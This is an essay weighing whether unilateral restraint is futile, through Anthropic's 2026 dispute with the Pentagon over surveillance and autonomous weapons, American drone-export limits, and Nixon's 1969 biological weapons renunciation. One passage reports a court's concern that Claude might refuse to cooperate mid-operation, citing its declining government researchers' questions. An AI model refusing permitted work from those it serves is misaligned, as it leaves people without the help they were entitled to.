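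## Anthropic's refusal to supply the Pentagon on its terms

A government that wants more autonomy in its weapons needs software, and the supplier may object to some uses of it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic was already a supplier and wanted to remain one, so it excluded only two uses. Within hours the Pentagon had an agreement with a competitor, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The quick replacement supports the futility argument, although it is less clear that OpenAI agreed to allow the two uses Anthropic had excluded.

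### The two excluded uses

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon expanded Anthropic's contract to as much as $200 million and kept the bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later tried to renegotiate. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) reports that he insisted Claude be available for "all lawful purposes".

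Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he warned that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

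His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. But he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

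The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. But Michael spoke openly to Pirate Wires about wanting autonomous weapons. American policy allows a commander to decide to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. If that decision counts as "human involvement", the two statements are compatible.

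On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to wind down, as the LessWrong post *AI 158* recounts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither man cited a legal authority, according to the law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth later designated the company under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief and which the courts have treated differently.

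In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the statute did not support it and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expected the full court to take the case, but by 20 November it had not decided whether to do so. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

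### What OpenAI replaced

OpenAI announced its agreement a few hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, but moving nearly all the work took about seven months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the Maven system, which the software company Palantir runs for the military, had switched months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. The ongoing lawsuit gave him a strong motive to say so, but nothing suggests that the military had to do without a frontier model.

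Anthropic was therefore replaceable as a general supplier. But the work that moved to other suppliers was intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, which Anthropic had been willing to keep supplying. It refused uses involving surveillance and weapons, which OpenAI claims to refuse too.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language OpenAI published is looser. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may forbid very little, since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not a person's approval of each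 shot.

OpenAI's control over how it delivers the models is a stronger safeguard. It runs them in the cloud, keeps its own safety software switched on, and involves its own cleared staff. A model that needs a data link can't steer a drone through jamming, though it might still help assign targets from a data centre. OpenAI also says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the published text, the sentence on testing cites the 2023 directive by date, but the sentence on human control has no date. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* also disputes the surveillance protections and calls OpenAI's account of them misleading at best.

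The Pentagon found a replacement for Claude in OpenAI the same day, but it obtained what Anthropic had refused only if OpenAI's limits do not hold. The public cannot check whether they hold because the relevant records are classified. Even if they do, OpenAI's contract does not bind xAI, so the Pentagon might still obtain what Anthropic refused by using Grok.

There is little sign that Anthropic's refusal stopped a weapon or surveillance programme already under way. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two exclusions had not delayed the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic withheld permission that might become useful only later, once the models were good enough.

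### Michael's argument from competition with China

Michael wanted that permission because of China. The Pentagon is trying to give greater autonomy to swarms of armed drones, underwater vehicles and other machines. He came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to competing with rivals that could do the same. SecurityWeek reported that he told a podcast he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for autonomy because "someday it'll be real". He thought a military couldn't base its plans on a supplier that might withdraw its software just as the technology became useful.

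Michael's main example was Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, which would put some weapons in space. Defenders might have 90 seconds to respond to an approaching Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might be unable to tell it from a decoy by eye. Michael argued that an automated response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*.

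This example supports automation, for the same reason that warships have automatic guns, but it is weaker as a case against Anthropic because Michael told Pirate Wires that the company was amenable on missile defence. The example also doesn't show whether a language model such as Claude would do the job.

The argument also differs from the futility argument. Anthropic did not expect its objection to make China give up autonomous weapons, so it matters little that China would build them anyway. Michael's claim is about *C*, the cost to the United States of going without. That cost would be high if Anthropic were the only competent supplier and low if others could replace it. In September Michael said that depending on any one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and that the transition had "been great". If he is right, the refusal did American defence little lasting harm.

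Even some of Anthropic's supporters accept his point about dependence. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, praised the refusal in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026) but said that, as defense secretary, he would probably have declined to use Anthropic's models. He compared the situation to Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, in a war he considered unjust, and argued that no military could give a contractor that power over a technology it relied on. But Patel objected to the government then threatening Anthropic's business with other companies, when it could have bought from one of half a dozen competitors.

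### Patel's estimate of the price of watching everyone

Patel doubts that the refusal will last, and his argument concerns surveillance. Governments can already lawfully collect a great deal of data, but no agency has enough people to watch every camera or read every message, and AI could do that work. To estimate what camera surveillance by AI would cost, he assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras, that a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data), and that an open-source model costs ten cents per million tokens.

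- A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that comes to about 3.15 billion tokens per camera, which cost 315 dollars.
- For 100 million cameras, the annual bill is about 31.5 billion dollars.

Patel rounds this to 30 billion. The camera count is uncertain, but it matters less than the frame rate. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*, put the number of cameras at about 70 million in 2018, which would lower the cost to 22 billion. But a person can walk past a shop camera in less than ten seconds, and checking every second would raise the cost to 315 billion.

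Patel says that a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper every year. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Patel's tenfold rate is near the low end of that range. But Epoch measured prices on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which may be a poor guide to the price of labelling video, and past price falls may not continue. After four more years at Patel's rate, one dollar would buy 100 billion tokens. The table shows the annual bill for his 100 million cameras if prices fall more slowly.

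| Year | Price falls tenfold a year | Price falls threefold a year | Price halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 2027 | $3.2 billion | $10.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 2028 | $315 million | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 2029 | $32 million | $1.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2030 | $3.2 million | $389 million | $2.0 billion |

Even in the slowest column, a rich government could afford the bill by 2030. But the estimate covers only the cost of having a model look at the pictures, not the full cost of a police state. Most of these cameras belong to shops, landlords and householders, so the government would also need access to them and a way to carry and store the pictures. It would have to recognise the same person on different cameras and employ people to act on the results.

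Patel concludes from the falling price and the spread of models that no company's refusal can be effective for long. If the best models of 2027 can run mass surveillance, all three leading companies could refuse to sell them for it, but he expects open models to match them within about twelve months, and the government could then use an open model instead. In the terms used earlier, *w* is close to 1 and the delay *d* is about a year.

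The delay for the cameras is shorter than he says, because his estimate uses the price of open models that already exist. An agency that only wanted to label camera frames in 2026 would have needed 30 billion dollars and access to the cameras, but not Claude. A year's delay makes more sense for the harder task that worried Amodei, which was combining many kinds of records into an account of one person's life.

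The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons. Amodei's complaint was that Claude made too many mistakes, and an open model that matches last year's Claude would make as many. Somebody would still have to make the open model reliable enough for combat and test it, and a low price per token would not speed up that work.

Patel accepts that a single refusal won't prevent mass surveillance, but he doesn't conclude that refusing is pointless or that Anthropic should have given in. He thinks that once surveillance is cheap, the main protection left is a shared expectation that American governments don't spy on their citizens en masse, and that a company strengthens this expectation when it refuses despite some harm to itself. He wants laws to provide the rest of the protection.

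### Does "someone else will do it" excuse doing it?

Even if Patel's forecast is right and another supplier will soon provide whatever Anthropic refuses to, it doesn't follow that Anthropic may as well provide it. A garage owner who certifies a car with failing brakes as safe can't defend himself by pointing out that the garage across the road would have done the same.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, and on that view the excuse is hard to dismiss.

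Glover did reject a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover answers that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even if nobody can perceive that share.

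But if one of these bandits stays at home, a hundred beans stay in the bowls, whereas the scientist who turns down the weapons job prevents no harm if an equally good scientist replaces him. In that case, Glover looks to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for other people. If there are none, a person who cares only about consequences has no reason to refuse. Glover also discusses Solzhenitsyn's principle that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspects that people who live by it can become possessive about their own virtue, refusing to take part while the harm goes ahead.

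Bernard Williams took up this charge in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. He thought it applied to a person whose attention is on himself and on how well the refusal reflects on him, but not to someone who won't take part in a cruel act because of what it does to the victim. Amodei did invoke his company's conscience, but the reasons he gave concerned soldiers, civilians and the liberties of Americans.

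Williams's reply defends the motives of people who refuse, but it doesn't show that they are right to refuse. A case in Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* goes further. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, because the man would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that both acted wrongly, because together they killed him. It is hard to see why the first gunman would have a better excuse if the second were only waiting to fire.

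A refusal does less good when another supplier is ready to step in, but that doesn't make a wrongful act innocent. The first question is therefore whether the act is wrongful. Amodei has a strong case against mass surveillance of citizens, which the Pentagon itself calls illegal. His case against the weapons depends on how reliable they are, and it would no longer hold if the models became dependable and somebody built the safeguards he asked for.

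Refusing can also make things worse. In a 1973 example by Williams, a chemist named George must decide whether to take a job in a weapons laboratory, knowing that if he declines, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. By leaving, Anthropic may have made room for a company that cares less about testing. This objection is stronger than simply saying that someone else will do the work, because it implies that staying would have prevented harm.

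### Terms, attention, precedent and influence

The clearest gain that supporters of the refusal can claim is a change to OpenAI's contract. On 2 March, three days after announcing its deal, OpenAI published an amendment that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers, a loophole Amodei had described the week before. The amendment also bars Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using OpenAI's services unless they sign a new agreement. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic.

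Public pressure probably helped. Users moved to Claude in protest, making it the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI then published the details of its contract. The gain looks smaller given that Anthropic's 2025 contract, which predated the dispute, already excluded both uses. OpenAI's surveillance clause covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" acts, so a government lawyer could argue that it doesn't prohibit other surveillance. OpenAI has kept the same three prohibitions in principles it published in July, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

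The dispute also drew in outsiders. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on their company's Gemini models. In October the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). Their support may make a law more likely, and a law would matter more than one company's terms if Patel is right about how quickly substitutes arrive.

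The legal precedent so far points the other way. The appeals court did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. One piece of evidence was that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Another was that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a breach of Claude's terms of use. (Amodei's February statement says that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations, which is hard to square with the second point.)

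The judges also held that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Patel hoped that Anthropic's refusal would encourage other companies to refuse, but unless the full court reverses the decision, those companies' lawyers will have a good reason to advise against refusing.

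Some critics had predicted this. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, says they call the company naive because they believe a state will inevitably crush a company that tries to set conditions on its use of something as powerful as AI. The state hasn't crushed Anthropic, however. The California ruling still blocks the broader designation, and on 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use an Anthropic model through Amazon's government cloud.

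Anthropic has lost the most influence over autonomous weapons, a use it objected to. In February it offered to help make AI reliable enough for them, but the Pentagon has since moved nearly all its classified work to other companies. If the military puts a frontier model in charge of a weapon, Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to help test it. How much that matters depends on whether OpenAI's engineers can refuse a use the Pentagon wants, after seeing Anthropic lose work when it refused.

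## American limits on exports of armed drones

Exports of armed drones are much easier to track than classified software contracts, because the aircraft appear in satellite pictures, military parades and wreckage, which lets researchers work out who sold them to whom. For most of the 2010s, the United States made the most advanced armed drones and sold them to almost nobody, while China and then Turkey sold theirs widely. Critics of the American limits conclude that restraint was futile, and some add that it created the competition.

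### A missile rule that also covered drones

The limits came mainly from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy announced in April 1987. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime now has 35 members. It is a set of political commitments, not a treaty, and each government ultimately decides what it exports.

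The strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A drone that carries 450 kilograms for 2,000 kilometres is below the payload threshold, so it falls into Category II, where governments have more freedom to approve a sale.

Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, stressed that a government can overcome this presumption, much as a prosecutor can overcome the presumption of innocence. He explained that the regime flatly rules out only the transfer of production facilities, but he thought most observers and members had treated the presumption as a ban.

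Drones fell under a missile rule because, in 1987, most of them flew one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles or made very short surveillance flights. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, stays in the air for hours and returns to base like an aeroplane, but it still met the Category I definition.

China never joined the regime, but it says it follows the guidelines and that its exported drones fall just below Category I. Turkey has been a member since 1997, but its best-selling Bayraktar TB2 is lighter than the Reaper and has a shorter range, so looser rules apply to it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αναθεωρεί την πυραυλική συνθήκη του 1987*, a Greek summary of a Reuters report.

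### Who sold armed drones

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts the aircraft each country delivers, and The National Interest quotes its figures for two five-year periods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts sales instead. Its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. The last row of the table converts the dataset's percentages into approximate numbers.

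| Period | What the figures count | United States | China | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 | Aircraft delivered | 3, all to Britain | 10, to 2 countries | no figure |
| 2014–18 | Aircraft delivered | 5, all to Britain | 153, to 13 countries | no figure |
| 2018–September 2023 | Sales | about 6 | about 18 | about 45 |

Turkey made 65 per cent of those 69 sales. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) gives 65 per cent as Turkey's share of the global military drone market, which would be a much bigger claim. The CNAS percentage leaves out Israel and Iran, which also export armed drones.

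Turkey has kept its lead. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which the British campaign group updated in November, lists 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. MALE stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance, the class that includes the Reaper and the TB2. Another eight countries that already had armed drones bought Turkish ones.

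### What changed in 2011

In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann assembled a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 and analysed which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them. They tested three kinds of explanation: security threats such as terrorism, the type of government, and the desire for status.

Threats were only part of the explanation, as states that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. The type of government had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. The study attributes the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies.

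Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones, according to Majalla's reprint of the full article. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

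The article lists France as the only country to which the United States exported armed drones in that period, whereas SIPRI lists only Britain. The article probably omits Britain because Britain already had armed drones and so was not a new owner. France had flown unarmed Reapers since 2014 and armed them in late 2019, after SIPRI's second period ended.

The comparison between the two periods is good evidence that supply mattered, because if autocrats had been keener on drones, we would expect to see that before 2011 too. But only three countries had armed drones by then, all of them democracies, and that is too few to show much about how the type of government affects acquisition. Data on which countries were pursuing drones may be more informative. Crisis Group (2024) points out that costs were also falling, which made drones attractive to countries that could not afford much air power.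 Cheaper drones should also have helped poor democracies, however, so falling costs alone don't explain why non-democracies pulled ahead.

The study measures the effect of China's decision to sell. It doesn't show that China would have stayed out of the market, or sold much less, if the United States had been selling too.

### The loosening of 2020 and 2025

In March 2018 the United States asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to move slower drones out of Category I, the strictest category. The regime decides by consensus, and after more than two years of meetings some members still had not agreed. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change on its own, treating Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in Category II. The change covered the Reaper, but cruise missiles and advanced combat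 drones remained under the presumption that exports would be denied.

Ford argued that the limits weren't stopping the spread of drones, because "these systems are spreading anyway", and that they made matters worse by leaving the market to the sellers who cared least about who got the drones. These claims are compatible, although Hirschman thought it difficult to argue at once that a policy is futile and that it backfires. The same number of countries could end up with drones but get them from less careful sellers. Xinhua reported that the White House also said the old standards had hurt American industry and weakened deterrence by constraining allies.

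In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) lists the official reasons, including reliable delivery to partners and the competitiveness of American companies. An unnamed official said the change would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters (2025) reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The Washington Institute (2025), which favoured loosening, noted that the government had not set out clear principles on which drones could go to whom.

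Another rule, from the Commerce Department, eased controls on certain civilian, dual-use and military drones and their parts from 13 August 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, one aim was to account for items that the government had treated as sensitive but that are now available worldwide. The futility argument was thus part of the case for the rule.

### Did American refusal create the competition?

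The strongest evidence that it did comes from the Middle East. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data* puts China's exports from 2008 to 2018 at 181 drones, 163 of them able to carry out strikes. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt bought about 57 per cent of the total. All three also buy American weapons, so the United States might have supplied their drones. Jordan asked for American drones in 2014 and was turned down, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and in 2016 it acquired six Chinese CH-4Bs. The Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping said that American restrictions were "precisely what gives China a great opportunity" (quoted in OODA Loop, 2018).

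That is evidence of diverted sales, but there is less evidence for CNAS's larger claim that American adherence to the regime "has given rise to competition" from China and Turkey. China had its own reasons to sell. The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) cites a forecast that countries other than the United States and its close allies would spend 56 billion dollars on military drones in a decade, and notes that both poor and rich countries want them.

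When Turkey tried to buy foreign drones such as the Israeli Heron in the 1990s, the conditions were onerous and it even needed Israelis to operate the system, according to TRT Global's *How Türkiye beat China and US to become drone leader*. The Turkish government decided in the early 2000s to build its own, a Baykar official says in TRT World's *How Türkiye beat China and the US to become a drone leader*. Baykar makes the TB2, and both outlets belong to Turkey's state broadcaster, so the account is flattering. If it is right, withholding did help create a competitor, but Israeli conditions had more to do with it than the American reading of the missile rules.

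Price matters too. Croatia agreed to pay about 95 million dollars for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly 16 million per aircraft. Germany is paying 1.9 billion euros for eight American SeaGuardians, a relative of the Reaper, or almost 240 million each. The packages are too different for a strict comparison, but a government with Croatia's budget would not have bought eight SeaGuardians. Tank and colleagues also attribute Turkey's success to quick delivery, a record in combat and lax export conditions. The TB2 would have kept all these advantages even if the United States had allowed Reaper sales.

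CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after it reinterpreted the missile rules in 2020. Meanwhile Turkey overtook China, whose sales had already peaked in 2014. American sales should have risen if the missile rules had been the main obstacle, but this is a weak test. Washington could still refuse sales on other grounds, and in 2021 the journalist Tony Osborne still described its limits as strict. Customers may also have settled on other suppliers by then. The figures do suggest that the missile rules were only one obstacle among several.

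### Who had to wait, and on whose terms

American refusal delayed some countries far more than others. In the earlier notation, *w* can stand for the chance that a particular buyer gets armed drones despite an American refusal. For Jordan *w* turned out to be 1, as it got them after a lag of about two years. Iraq received Chinese drones in early 2015 and used them in a strike that December. France, an American ally, armed its Reapers four years later and at one point needed American permission to deploy them armed. Italy received American approval in 2015 but had no operational armed Reapers until late 2023, though Italian budget problems and political opposition caused much of that delay.

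The limits therefore seem to have held back democracies more than the states that worried American officials, which is the main complaint in the Foreign Affairs article. But the article also predicts that looser American rules will probably speed up proliferation overall, because more democracies will buy armed drones. This implies that the limits did keep down the number of countries with armed drones, though perhaps by holding back the wrong ones.

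The Chinese substitutes were also worse. Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018) describes them as cheaper and less powerful than the Reaper. Jordan was unhappy with its CH-4Bs and put them up for sale. By 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had reportedly left Iraq with one working CH-4. A poor drone might still be good enough for striking insurgents with no air defences, but sales figures overstate how well these drones replaced American ones for buyers who wanted an aircraft that would still be flying in five years.

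The United States also lost some influence. Under its 2015 policy, buyers had to follow international law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. If they broke these conditions, the United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition. China attaches fewer conditions. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power think tank, argued that the limits were driving security partners "into the arms of China", which gained influence and intelligence from its sales.

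The United States lost this influence only over buyers it would have accepted. Turkey delivered five TB2s to Burkina Faso in the spring of 2022, and that August the country's army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians. Victims and their families blamed drones. American conditions might have prevented such deaths, but Washington was very unlikely to sell Reapers to Burkina Faso under any reading of the missile rules. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are better examples of lost influence. Even there, the conditions would have protected civilians only if American officials had been willing to ground a partner's aircraft during a war.

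### The regime's record on missiles

Supporters of the regime argue that drones are a poor measure of its success because it was written for missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that the regime has been credited with slowing or stopping missile programmes. Ford, who argued for looser rules on drones, agreed that it had worked quite well for most of its history. He thought members had shown much more restraint than they would have without it, and that responsible governments outside the regime had followed its example. He wrote that the worst missile sales came from non-members such as North Korea and Iran.

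Proving that the regime stopped any particular missile programme is difficult, since programmes also fail for lack of money or skill. But the claim is plausible, because far fewer customers have an everyday use for a long-range missile than for a drone that can patrol a border, so a handful of cautious suppliers can account for more of the missile market.

Supporters also worry about precedent, because the regime has no court to decide what its guidelines mean. If the United States may decide by itself that a Reaper is more like an F-16 than a missile, another member could reinterpret the guidelines to sell something more dangerous. The rise in drone sales doesn't show whether they are right, because most of it began before 2020 or involved lighter drones such as the TB2. Even so, reinterpreting a shared rule to win back drone customers puts its limits on missiles at some risk, and the benefit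 so far has been small.

### Selling and building

Throughout these years the United States kept building and using armed drones. Hawser (2017), in *Armed UAVs*, cites a count of 563 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President Obama, against 57 under President Bush. American companies lost sales and diplomats lost some influence because of the refusal to export, but American forces gave up nothing. A state that renounced armed drones altogether would face a very different *C*, and the export figures don't show how large it would be.

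The American export limits also can't show how rivals would respond to a state that never built armed drones. American strikes showed other governments what the weapon could do, just as the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine later did for Turkey's TB2. The United States was therefore adding to the demand for armed drones while limiting the supply. If it had never built them, demand might have grown more slowly, though Israel was using them by the mid-2000s.

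Although the United States refused to sell finished aircraft, it did not withhold the parts. ProPublica reported that wreckage of TB2s contained components from American, Canadian and other foreign manufacturers, including antennas and fuel pumps. Turkey could turn such parts into a reliable aircraft, but most countries can't. Indonesia, for example, spent at least seven years developing its own armed drone before cancelling it in 2022. It now flies Chinese drones and has begun to receive Turkish ones.

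These larger aircraft still come from a few countries, unlike the small attack drones in Ukraine, which people can assemble from parts sold openly. (American controls on AI chips also depend on there being few suppliers.) An agreement among the United States, Israel, China and Turkey could therefore have slowed the spread of the larger drones considerably, at least until Iran and others caught up. But China and Turkey had little reason to sign one while they were winning the customers.

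## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The United States limited exports of armed drones but kept building and using them. It had gone much further with biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or other living agents to sicken people, livestock or crops. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all such weapons, although no treaty yet required him to and the Soviet Union made no matching promise. Over the next two decades, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest known biological weapons programme, one of the best examples supporting the argument that unilateral restraint is futile.

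### What Nixon ended

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, reports that the American stockpile included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Nixon's written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. It directed the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and it supported the principles of Britain's draft treaty. The order allowed research to continue for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. It also allowed work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where scientists needed it to decide what defences were required.

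Nixon placed looser limits on chemical weapons. The United States promised not to use them first but kept a stock for retaliation, and it exempted tear gas and herbicides, which its forces were using in Vietnam.

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can make some of them too, so it was unclear which policy covered them. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Officials offered Nixon three choices: give up all toxins, give up only those that came from living organisms, or keep everything. In February 1970 he gave up all of them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been lobbying his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described the decision in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Kissinger told him that the only part of his paper that mattered to Nixon was a section on the president's credibility. It quoted a newspaper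 editorial that asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but the question evidently worked.)

A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### Why the weapons were easy to give up

In October 1969 National Security Council staff summarised the military case for biological weapons, which was weak. Nobody could reliably predict how far a biological attack would spread or how many people it would affect. Retaliation in kind would be slow, because the victim first had to realise it had been attacked, then deliver its own agents and wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. Incapacitating agents seemed useful only against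 an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. The staff judged the political consequences of a full programme unacceptable, and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed one.

The armed services hadn't been keen on biological weapons either. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, had great trouble getting any of them to want its products. An air force needs to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on how much of an agent it takes to infect a person. Scientists knew this dose for tularaemia, a bacterial disease, because Seventh-day Adventists who refused to kill had volunteered to be infected and then treated. As far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still didn't buy a tularaemia weapon.

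These reasons matter for the futility argument because none of them depends on Soviet behaviour. If retaliation in kind achieves nothing, a rival's biological weapons give a state no reason to have its own. The staff thought a Soviet biological attack alongside or after a nuclear one was a credible but tenuous threat. The defense secretary's office still recommended only defensive research, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

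Wright is more sceptical and sees the decision as partly a compromise, in which Nixon satisfied critics by giving up the weapons with the least military use while keeping tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam. This reading is hard to dispute, and although it makes the renunciation less noble, it also explains why it was possible.

### Keeping a cheap weapon unattractive

The staff summary noted that biological agents were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could produce them, but it did not argue that American restraint would make other countries less likely to try. Meselson had been making that argument since 1963, when an Army colonel gave him a tour of Fort Detrick. The colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high with fake windows and said it made anthrax spores, which would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons.

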